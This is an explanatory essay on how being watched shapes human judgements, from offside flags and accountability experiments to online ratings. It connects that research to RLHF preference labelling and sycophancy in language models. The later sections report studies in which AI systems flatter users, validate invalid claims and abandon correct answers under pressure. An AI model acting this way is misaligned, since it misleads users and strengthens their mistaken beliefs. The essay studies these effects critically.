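Most research on matches played behind closed doors concerns the main referee. Assistant referees, who stand on the touchline close to the spectators, judge offside. A player is offside if, when a teammate plays the ball, they are in the opponents' half and closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. The assistant raises a flag, and the attack ends. Offside depends on position, so it has a definite answer, unlike the severity of a foul, but the assistant has only an instant to decide.

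Wühr, Furley and colleagues (2025), in *A Home Advantage in Offside Decisions in German Professional Football (Soccer)*, examined 1,836 Bundesliga matches from six seasons. Assistant referees flagged home teams offside about 0.23 times more per match than visitors, but home teams also attack more, and a team that attacks more should be offside more often. The researchers therefore divided each team's offside decisions by its shots. By this measure home teams did better, with a score of about 0.20 against 0.22 for visitors.

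The difference is small. If assistant referees had flagged home teams as often per shot as visiting teams, they would have raised the flag about one more time every three matches.

The difference grew with attendance, with the home team's score falling by a further 0.024 relative to the visitors' for each additional 10,000 spectators, although attendance explained only 2.4% of the variation between matches. Wühr and colleagues acknowledge the usual objection that bigger clubs have bigger stadiums. Their fitted line also implies that assistants favour visitors when the crowd is smaller than about 27,000, which is hard to explain as pressure from home supporters. The researchers suspect the relationship is not linear.

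They then compared about 350 matches without spectators with 359 that had more than 30,000. With large crowds, home teams' offside scores were 0.05 lower than visitors'. Without spectators, the difference was 0.002. The contrast was only just significant (p = 0.047). The comparison also doesn't entirely remove the problem of club size, because small grounds could appear only in the empty group.

The offside score has a more serious weakness: it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that opportunities to be offside rise in proportion to shots. A home team that keeps the ball near the penalty area can shoot repeatedly without anyone running behind the defence, while a visiting team that relies on counter-attacks may produce few shots but many close offside calls. Visitors would then have a higher score even if every flag was correct. A flag also stops an attack that might have ended in a shot, so offside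 decisions affect both parts of the calculation.

Empty stadiums make this worse, because home teams shoot less in them. If a home team took 1.3 fewer shots, as in the McCarrick study, and assistant referees flagged it for offside as often as before, its offside score would rise by about 0.02, two-fifths of the change that Wühr and colleagues attribute to the missing spectators. A better study would use recorded player positions to check whether each flag was right.

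Even if spectators do affect offside flags, social pressure might not be the cause. In a full stadium, many supporters wear the home team's colours, so home players may stand out less against the background. In an earlier laboratory study by Wühr and colleagues, participants missed more offsides when the attackers blended into the background more than the defenders did. Closing a stadium removes both the coloured shirts and the booing, so their effects cannot be separated in the data.

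### Did video referees help?

The Bundesliga introduced video assistant referees in 2017. They sit outside the stadium and can replay a scene, which should protect them from the crowd and the speed of play. Wühr and colleagues compared three seasons before the change with three after it. The home team's advantage in offside scores was 0.030 before and 0.020 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

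The researchers infer that video referees cannot remove the bias and may share it. Video referees see the crowd's reactions on their screens, most have long experience on the field, and they may sympathise with a colleague who is about to be booed. They can also only advise the main referee, who makes the final decision amid the noise.

The data do not support such a strong conclusion, because the uncertainty is wide enough to include both a complete disappearance of the bias and a considerable increase. Video referees were also supposed to correct an offside error only if the attack had ended in a goal. Most flags stop play long before that, so the video referee could not have changed them. The database does not record how often video referees made corrections. The study therefore shows that adding video review did not clearly reduce the overall bias in offside calls, but it provides little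 evidence about how a remote judge decides, which would matter for remote review of preference labels.

There is little other evidence on video referees. Reade and colleagues tested whether video referees changed the effect of playing behind closed doors and found no significant difference, but few of their closed matches came from years when video referees were in use. Wühr and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Dufner and colleagues, which suggests that video referees reduced home advantage, possibly by making decisions fairer, although its direct tests of the change were not statistically significant either.

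## Does being watched change how people judge and rate?

A referee hears the crowd while deciding, but a paid rater's work is more often reviewed later. Psychologists use the term accountability for the expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone else. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research and asked when accountability weakens people's biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse.

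How being watched changes people's judgments depends largely on what they know about the audience and whether they have already made up their minds. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017), in an interview in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that accountability almost always changes decisions but that most forms of it do not improve them.

### Four audiences for the same opinions

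In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. The experimenter told one group that their answers were anonymous and would go to researchers at another institution. Three other groups expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. One of the three knew nothing about that person's politics, one expected a consistent liberal, and one expected a consistent conservative.

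Half the people wrote down their thoughts before giving their views on a seven-point scale, and the other half wrote them down afterwards. Everyone knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves, and to whom.

The researchers also scored the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. A flat statement that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. A passage that considered both victims and criminals and supported the death penalty only under certain conditions scored 5.

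| Expected audience | Views, after writing thoughts | Views, given first | Complexity of thoughts written before giving views | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal audience expressed views 0.7 points more liberal than people with no audience, and those expecting a conservative one expressed views 0.4 points more conservative. Most participants leaned liberal, which probably made them less willing to move to the right. People who did not know their audience's politics barely changed their views, but they thought about the issues in a more complex way.

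People who gave their views straight away hardly shifted. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to adopt the audience's position almost automatically to avoid the effort of thinking. Instead, people seem to have prepared for the conversation by imagining how the other person saw the issue, and to have adopted some of that outlook. Adjusting for the thoughts people had listed reduced the shift but did not eliminate it, so people may also have changed their stated views slightly more than their thinking had changed.

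If raters behave the same way, those who click within seconds may be less open to this kind of influence than those who stop to consider what a reviewer would want. Giving raters more time would then help only if they spent it thinking about the answers.

Accountability had a different effect on people who had already committed themselves to a position. Their thoughts were simpler and more one-sided than those of committed people without an audience, apparently because they were preparing a defence. A data firm that asks raters to explain a label after they have chosen it may likewise get a justification and little reconsideration.

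### When an audience makes people more careful

More complex thinking is not always more accurate, but other experiments did find better judgements. Tetlock and colleagues reported that people who expected to justify themselves relied less on first impressions, took more account of the pressures on others and were less overconfident when predicting someone's behaviour.

Tetlock told Beck that this takes carefully designed conditions. Before they decide, people have to know that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know. They must also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. It helps if they believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. If they think the audience has no right to influence them, they may assert their own views more strongly or stop making an effort.

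It also matters whether people have to justify how they reached a judgement or how it turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that people in laboratory studies tended to do better when they had to explain their methods than when they had to answer for the outcome. For example, they gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project.

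But participants in most of those studies did not know which methods their evaluators approved of. Employees usually do, and Patil and colleagues warn that they may follow the accepted procedure, even a bad one, to look competent. Patil and colleagues also suspect that experimenters treated people who had to explain their methods with more respect, often by offering them an interview, which could account for some of the benefit.

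The advantage may not extend to every task either. Patil and colleagues describe one experiment in which accountability for results worked better when people had to judge something as a whole. Choosing between two replies to a worried user is arguably such a task.

*Do the Right Thing* studied real agency staff in a simulated advertising meeting. It found that accountability could encourage them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

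### Wanting approval and wanting to be right

People may go along with others because they want approval, or because they treat other people's opinions as evidence. Referees may respond to crowd noise for both reasons. One way to distinguish the two is to check whether the change lasts after the audience leaves. Tetlock described to Beck what he calls elastic-band shifts, in which people move towards an audience's position and return to their own once the audience has gone. Someone who had learned something from the audience would have no reason to change back.

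That test is imperfect because people can adopt an audience's position without noticing and then keep it. It is still useful because a label that changes when nobody is watching cannot reflect the rater's settled opinion.

People can also adopt others' opinions when little approval is at stake. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran an experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. They needed random assignment because a comment may have many up-votes simply because it is good.

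An artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25%. Some of this increase came from people changing their opinions and some from more people voting. Artificial negative ratings had no such lasting effect because users corrected them.

The site worked much like Reddit, where other users do not see who cast a vote, so a wish for approval is an unlikely explanation, although some voters may have enjoyed siding with a popular comment. A rater who can see how others have labelled an answer might be influenced in the same way, even without wanting to please anyone. Hiding the earlier labels should prevent this, but making the rater anonymous would not.

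Social influence can make people harsher. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which scientific reviewers saw made-up scores attributed to other reviewers. The reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. They lowered 64% of scores that had started high but raised only 24% of those that had started low.

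Reviewers may take a colleague's low score as a sign that they missed a flaw, or worry that their enthusiasm looks naive. Readers of a news site have less reason to look rigorous. If raters behave similarly, they may copy one another's criticisms in a workplace that values rigour and one another's praise in one that values friendliness.

### Public stars and private verdicts

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) examines an online labour market where employers' public and private opinions of the same work can be compared directly. Employers use the platform to hire freelancers for tasks such as programming and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer gives the freelancer a public rating of up to five stars. The share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

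In April 2013 the platform also began asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project. It promised not to show the answers to the freelancer or to future employers.

| Private answer: would you hire this person again? | Share of employers | Share of these who publicly gave more than 4.75 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
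| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

More than a quarter of the employers who would definitely not rehire a freelancer still gave that person at least four stars in public. Hardly any employers gave a low public rating to a freelancer they would definitely rehire.

From June 2014 the platform collected the private ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the following months, their average fell while the average public rating for the same contracts rose. The public and private questions differed, and an employer might give a skilled freelancer full marks but not want to work with them again. That difference would not explain why the two ratings moved in opposite directions.

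Fear of a bad rating in return is not a good explanation either, because the platform revealed neither side's rating until both had submitted one or the deadline had passed. But freelancers could still complain or refuse further work. In a survey by the platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive public rating.

After ten months, the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches. This change helps to separate fear from kindness as motives for high ratings, because a freelancer usually could not tell which employer had given which rating, but a low score could now make it harder for the freelancer to get work. The private ratings immediately began to rise. The tone of employers' written comments changed little, which suggests the work had not suddenly improved.

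In *Reputation Inflation* (2020), a later version of the paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden argue that employers who feared only retaliation had no reason to change their ratings, since their identities were still hidden. The increase in ratings therefore suggests that many did not want to harm the freelancer's prospects. Some employers may have doubted that the ratings were anonymous, so the evidence does not rule out fear. But it suggests that hiding a rater's identity is not enough if the rater cares how the rating affects the person being judged.

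An employer who rates a freelancer leniently is more like a rater who spares a user embarrassment than one who worries about a supervisor. But the comparison is limited, because an employer can give everybody five stars, while a rater who compares two answers has to reject one, so general leniency doesn't affect the label. Leniency matters only when one answer is the kinder choice, as in a mixed pair. Also, no freelancer loses work when a rater rejects an answer, and many raters never deal with the user.

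Experiments on staff appraisals test whether people rate work differently when they expect to discuss it with the person who did it. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students acted as supervisors and rated a fictitious subordinate's clerical work. Some expected to give the subordinate feedback, some saw a self-rating attributed to the subordinate, and some did both. Either condition alone made students more lenient towards poor work, and students in both conditions gave the highest ratings.

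*Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002) found a similar pattern among 261 students. The subordinate's opinion of their own work influenced the ratings when the work was poor but not when it was good.

A subordinate's self-rating, like a user's remark that they are proud of a poem, might make a judge reluctant to disappoint the person, but the judge could also treat it as evidence that the work has merits. The effect of expecting to give feedback is better evidence of social pressure, because the expectation contains no information about the quality of the work. Since the subordinates were fictitious and the supervisors were students, these experiments show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size in a workplace.

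### Hiding judges from one another

Scientific reviewers often discuss a paper after they have each read it, and a junior reviewer may hesitate to contradict a well-known professor. At the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether anonymity would help. They randomly divided papers and reviewers into two groups, each with 289 reviewers. Reviewers in one group could see the names of the others on the same paper, and those in the other group could not.

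When reviewers could see each other's names, final decisions were closer to the scores of senior reviewers. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers tested several other questions in the same trial, so it could be due to chance. Anonymous reviewers posted slightly more often than named ones (0.53 posts per reviewer per paper, compared with 0.46), but this difference was not quite significant.

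The extra posts came mostly from senior reviewers. Junior reviewers wrote about as much under their own names as anonymously, which does not fit the idea that the presence of senior colleagues silences them. They might still have changed what they wrote when named. Anonymity had no detectable effect on how polite reviewers were, and the conference accepted about 36% of papers in one group and 37% in the other.

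In both groups of the trial, the meta-reviewer, who oversees the discussion of a paper, could see every reviewer's name. Reviewers who wanted to impress the meta-reviewer had the same reason to do so in either group. Similarly, if a data firm hid raters from one another but not from their supervisor, the raters would still have an audience.

Secrecy can also protect favouritism. After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics, figure skating's governing body stopped disclosing which judge had given which mark. It hoped this would make votes harder to trade, because judges could not check whether their partners had kept the deal. The economist Eric Zitzewitz found in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014) that the advantage skaters gained from having a judge from their own country on the panel grew slightly after the reform.

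Anonymity made it harder for judges to monitor each other, but also for journalists and the public to monitor the judges, so a judge who wanted to help a compatriot had less reason to fear exposure. Other scoring rules changed in the same reform, so anonymity may not have caused the increase in favoritism, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

The effect of secrecy therefore depends on how the audience had been influencing judgments. Hiding labels from reviewers at a data firm could improve the labels if those reviewers push raters to approve of agreeable answers, but make them worse if the reviewers catch raters who choose whatever matches their own beliefs.

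### Politeness to a computer

A user who rates an answer in a live chat has just been talking to the system that produced it. In 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney tested whether people are polite to computers in such a situation. Participants worked on a task with a computer and then evaluated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one elsewhere or on paper. Those who used the same computer for the evaluation rated it more favourably.

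People also tend to be kinder to human interviewers who ask about their own performance. The participants presumably knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt, so the situation may have triggered a habit of politeness from human conversation.

The habit may have weakened as computers became familiar. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the classic politeness experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer this way. She suggested that they may do so only with new kinds of technology. A chatbot that thanks its users and remembers what they said is much more like a person than the machines in either experiment, so we can't safely apply either result to it.

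If users are polite to chatbots, the effect on training would depend on how the developer collects feedback. Politeness could easily produce more thumbs-up ratings when users rate one reply at a time. It would have less effect when they choose between two replies from the same model, because both would benefit equally. Politeness could still favour the warmer reply if rejecting it feels ruder.

### What checks on annotators reward

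Suppose a data firm checks each rater's choices against those of colleagues. One rater thinks the answer that corrects the user is better, but expects 60% of colleagues to prefer the one that agrees with the user. If the firm compares the rater with one randomly selected colleague, choosing the agreeing answer gives a 60% chance of a match, and choosing the correction gives a 40% chance. If the firm uses the majority of five colleagues who decide independently, the chances become 68% and 32%, so the rater's honest choice is even less likely to match.

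The incentive to match other raters can also favour the truth. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues tended to choose the correction, so a rater who wanted to match them would usually have been safest choosing it too. Agreement checks are therefore more likely to strengthen whatever preference is already common among raters than to push them all towards flattery.

Measures of agreement between raters also cannot detect a bias that all the raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that stressful working conditions might shift many raters' choices in the same direction. The raters' agreement would then give a false impression of quality.

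Firms that check raters against the designers' gold labels often mix unmarked test items with ordinary ones, so a rater has reason to treat every comparison as a possible test. At first the rater may not know what the designers want, and in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people thought harder when they didn't know their audience's views. But each correction from a reviewer reveals more about the reviewer's taste, so an experienced rater may eventually know the audience's views well. People in the experiment shifted their opinions when they knew what their audience thought.

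Raters whose work is reviewed may learn to apply the designers' standards, which is what a developer wants if those standards are good. But they may also learn something the designers never intended, for instance that reviewers question harsh choices more often than kind ones. A rater could then avoid being questioned by choosing the kind answer whenever the comparison is close.

It is uncertain how strongly real raters respond to such incentives. The experiments on students, employers and scientific reviewers varied who could see or hear about a judgement, but none asked people to choose between two answers from a language model. They make it plausible that visibility affects preference labels, but they do not show how much.

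### Rejecting money to teach a machine fairness

Raters who know their choices will train an AI have another reason to choose differently. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, in which case neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

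In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10, each offering them between $1 and $6. Half of the proposals supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their decisions would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training.

People in the training group rejected more of the unfair offers (those of $3 or less), but the groups responded to fair offers in the same way. Whether the proposal came from an AI or a person made no significant difference.

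The training group may have rejected unfair offers out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would offer them more money later. So in a second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the AI they trained would make offers only to other people. These participants also rejected more unfair offers than people who were not training an AI.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same change in behaviour across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI also kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again, knowing their choices would no longer train anything.

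That persistence makes it less likely that participants simply wanted to impress an audience, because a change made for that reason should have reversed once the audience was gone. Treiman and colleagues think participants had formed a habit. If raters form habits like this, telling them halfway through a project that nobody will use their labels might not restore the choices they would have made at the start.

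Rejecting a $3 offer could cost participants at most 15 cents, because their bonus was 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. People might be less principled with more money at stake. But raters usually give up no money when they choose one answer over another, so the low stakes do not make the game a worse model of rating.

The design also leaves some doubt about what caused the change. In the 2023 experiment, people in the training group saw a picture of a webcam with a note that the offer would be used to train AI, while the control group saw no webcam. The picture was meant as a reminder, but it may also have made people feel watched, which may partly explain why they rejected unfair offers.

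The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool told Washington University in St. Louis that people may not have been thinking about the AI's future behaviour, and that training may simply have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. In a follow-up, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, people trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make later. Across three experiments, they again rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them more both immediately and in the later session.

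People in the game moved towards the obvious fair choice, but preference labelling often has no such obvious standard. If raters learn that their labels will train a model, those who think an assistant should above all be truthful might become stricter with the agreeing answer about fingernails, while those who think it should above all be supportive might become more lenient.

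## Does it matter who the rater is in relation to the user?

Raters judge answers to their own prompts in author-coupled labelling, and answers to a stranger's prompts in independent labelling. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models, and therefore more sycophantic language models, than independent labelling does. They argue for this conjecture but do not test it. Their experiments scored answers with existing public reward models and did not compare the two ways of collecting labels.

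### Why authors might reward agreement

The argument depends on self-agreement, the tendency of raters to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Suppose one person in five believes nails grow after death. In the mixed pair about fingernails, believers pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everybody else picks it 25% of the time. If a randomly chosen stranger rates the pair, the agreeing answer has a 36% chance of winning. If the user who wrote the prompt rates it, and meant what they wrote, the rater is a believer and the chance rises to 80%.

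The numbers are illustrative. In the example, nobody is trying to please anyone, and authors differ from strangers only in how often they share the mistake.

Replacing authors with strangers doesn't prevent raters from agreeing out of kindness, because a stranger can feel for the user too. Suppose some raters who know better still choose the agreeing answer to spare the user embarrassment, so that non-believers pick it 40% of the time instead of 25%. The chance that a random stranger picks the agreeing answer then rises from 36% to 48%. Independent labelling should therefore help only to the extent that self-agreement is the cause, and Shapira and colleagues make their conjecture conditional on self-agreement contributing significantly.

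Strangers' beliefs can bias a reward model without making it sycophantic. For example, strangers who think a four-day working week should become standard will tend to prefer answers in favour of it, whatever the user thinks. A reward model trained on their labels may learn to favour the four-day week. When users rate answers to their own questions, supporters reward answers in favour and opponents reward answers against, so the preferred answers agree with whoever asked. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can favour the user's view on both sides of an issue at once, so collecting equal numbers of supporters and opponents would not cancel the effect.

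All this assumes that authors believe what they write. An author who types a false claim to test a model knows the right answer and will presumably reward the model that gives it. Authors also know things that strangers do not, such as what they meant by the question and whether the advice fits their circumstances. OpenAI's contractors had to guess what an absent customer wanted. An author may vote for an agreeable answer because they are better informed than a stranger who would have voted against it.

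### Agreement in three collections of labels

Sharma and colleagues provided the first evidence from real labels. In Anthropic's data, they found that matching the user's views helped predict which answer raters preferred. Shapira and colleagues note that this held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities of the answers. But Anthropic's crowdworkers were rating answers to their own messages, and without labels from independent raters for comparison, the finding cannot show whether having written the messages affected their ratings.

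In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same preference in three datasets: HH-RLHF (the Anthropic data), Chatbot Arena (votes from visitors to the Arena site) and Community Alignment (a newer collection from Meta). They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. An AI judge then rated how agreeable each answer was on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them.

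Their main measure is a win–loss margin, the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) | Wins for the more agreeable answer, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
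| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters chose the more agreeable answer about three times in five when the two answers differed. In Community Alignment, raters had almost no preference. Two other AI judges gave results in the same direction. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, an earlier study of four preference datasets also found that preferred answers were only slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones.

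Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so the overall margins are weak evidence about sycophancy. The researchers therefore divided the comparisons by subject and by whether the user's claim was valid. Some of the resulting margins are below, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
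| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The last row is the most troubling for Chatbot Arena, whose voters favoured validating answers more strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid than when the user's factual claim was correct. HH-RLHF crowdworkers showed the same pattern only slightly, and Community Alignment annotators tended towards the opposite.

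The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. In a category close to that minimum, chance could easily move the margin by five points or more, so a margin of −2.3 may not really differ from zero. A margin of +23.4 is too large to dismiss as chance.

Other ways of splitting the data also gave inconsistent results. When the stakes of the user's claim went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Preferences for validation were stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. This could be because the user was also the person voting, although a considerate stranger might react to such a user in the same way.

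Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pull towards agreement is weak and confined to certain mixtures of claims, users and instructions. They think this undermines the simple account in which models learn flattery because annotators generally like it. The overall margins support their conclusion, as does a separate count of answers that agreed when they should have objected. These were only slightly more common among preferred answers than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about equally common among both in Community Alignment. But the weak average understates the pull on questions like one about a quarrel with a friend, where it is the strongest in the table.

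The margins may also overstate or understate how raters feel about agreement itself, because the two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models. If the better model is also more agreeable, the votes it wins for quality will look like a preference for agreement.

Raters might contribute to sycophancy even if they never favour a false belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters can have good reasons to reward validation, but the model can still learn that agreeing with users is rewarded in general.

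### Who wrote the prompts

In all three datasets, the people who rated the answers also wrote at least some of the prompts, so the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment is not a clean test of the author-coupling conjecture.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response "as if they had written the requests". Bai and colleagues, who collected the data, report that the crowdworkers did write the requests, so HH-RLHF is author-coupled. The crowdworkers also had little guidance about what counted as helpful.

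Community Alignment, the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), mixes opening prompts that the researchers fixed in advance with ones that the annotators made up. Annotators wrote every later message themselves. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and in each turn the annotator chose among four answers.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who rated the answers | Answers compared |
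|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | The rater | 115 paid crowdworkers, all in English | Two |
| Chatbot Arena | The rater | Visitors to a public website | Two, usually from different models |
| Community Alignment | The researchers for some opening prompts, the rater for the rest | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries, mostly not in English | Four, written to reflect diverse values |

If raters preferred agreement only because they had written the prompts themselves, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena should show similar preferences. They do overall, but their margins differ by 20 points on invalid moral claims. The conjecture could still hold if Arena visitors are more likely than crowdworkers to mean what they write, since they would then have a stronger preference for responses that agree with them. This is plausible, but the datasets do not record whether anyone was sincere.

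Community Alignment differs from the other two in several ways that could reduce its margin. Zhang and colleagues were worried that language models tend to give similar answers, leaving raters little to choose between, so they instructed a model to write several answers at once that represented different values. In the first turn they added an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. Answers that represent different values can still agree with the user to the same extent, which may be why 70% of the comparisons were ties.

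Zhang and colleagues also supervised their annotators more closely. They trained the annotators, tested their attention, and had people check the explanations they wrote for 44% of the choices in the dataset. An annotator who expects a checker to read the explanation has an immediate audience, and may find it hard to defend a choice by writing that the answer was flattering. The low margin in Community Alignment could therefore be partly due to its audience, its answers, its mix of countries or its partly independent prompts, and comparing the datasets cannot separate these effects.

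A comparison within Community Alignment would be fairer, since its annotators rated answers both to prompts they had written and to prompts they had not. The topics would still differ, because people choose to write about different things than researchers choose for them.

### Preferences of people in the user's position

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign who receives an agreeable answer, so differences in model quality and conversation topic don't bias the comparison. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with disputes between people.

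In two of their experiments, a total of 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Participants did not know this, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

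Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also reported more trust in the source that had sided with them. In the live chat and in one of the two experiments with imagined disputes, they were about 13% more inclined to return to it.

People who imagined themselves in a stranger's dispute preferred agreement at least as strongly as people discussing their own lives. On a seven-point scale, sycophancy raised the quality rating by 0.64 and 0.90 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.46 in the real ones. The experiments differed in other ways, such as conversation length, so the gap between these figures may not mean much. The results do suggest that putting a person in the user's place can be enough to make them prefer agreement, even when they bring little of the belief that a self-agreeing rater is supposed to bring to the task.

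That would weaken the case for independent labelling, because raters who work on strangers' prompts often have to put themselves in the user's place. A contractor who tries hard to imagine what the user wanted could end up sharing the user's partiality.

Sycophantic replies also made participants more convinced that they had been in the right, by between one and two points on the seven-point scale. So a user who rates an answer to their own prompt may be judging it by a belief that the answer has just strengthened. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", so instructing such a rater to choose the most objective answer might make little difference.

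In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. This had no significant effect on how people rated the reply's quality, so a friendly tone was not the explanation.

The researchers had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read their attempts at one as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise. Each participant also rated only one kind of reply, whereas a preference label records a choice between alternatives.

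### When users can choose

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did include a neutral model and a choice. They asked 500 people to have short conversations about a personal matter with three unlabeled AI systems, in random order. One affirmed the person's views, one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the person's views. The researchers gave all three the same instructions about tone.

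When participants were asked which system they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging system were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

In another of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral system. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support and for making them feel recognised, but the two systems did not differ significantly in how much practical advice or new perspective people felt they got. This fits the reasons in the first experiment. Many users seem to have chosen the conversation they enjoyed without believing it contained the best advice.

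The question "Which would you like to continue talking to?" prompts people to consider their own comfort, so a question about accuracy might have produced a different majority. Novelty does not seem to explain the preference, since people who used the same systems for three weeks kept rating the sycophantic one as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one.

Ibrahim and colleagues define sycophancy more broadly than many researchers do. Their system affirmed people's views whether or not those views were justified. Some of the 54.6% may have been right about their situation and chosen a system that correctly affirmed their view. The result shows that users like affirmation, which is less serious than liking false affirmation.

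### Accuracy and approval

People often say they want the truth from AI. In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, they mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites that survey and examines whether people also approve of the more truthful assistant.

They created four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its instructions. An objective version put accuracy and independent judgement ahead of agreement, but was also meant to be respectful. A soft-sycophantic version was supportive and criticised only gently, and a hard-sycophantic version agreed even at the expense of the facts. The baseline had no special instructions. All four performed about equally well on neutral test questions, so the instructions had not reduced any version's knowledge.

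The researchers then tested how well each version kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

| Version | Accuracy after repeated pressure | Main result in the users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
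| Baseline | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the baseline |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the baseline |

The objective version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and people also trusted it less than the baseline. People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline, although this difference was less certain after correction for multiple tests.

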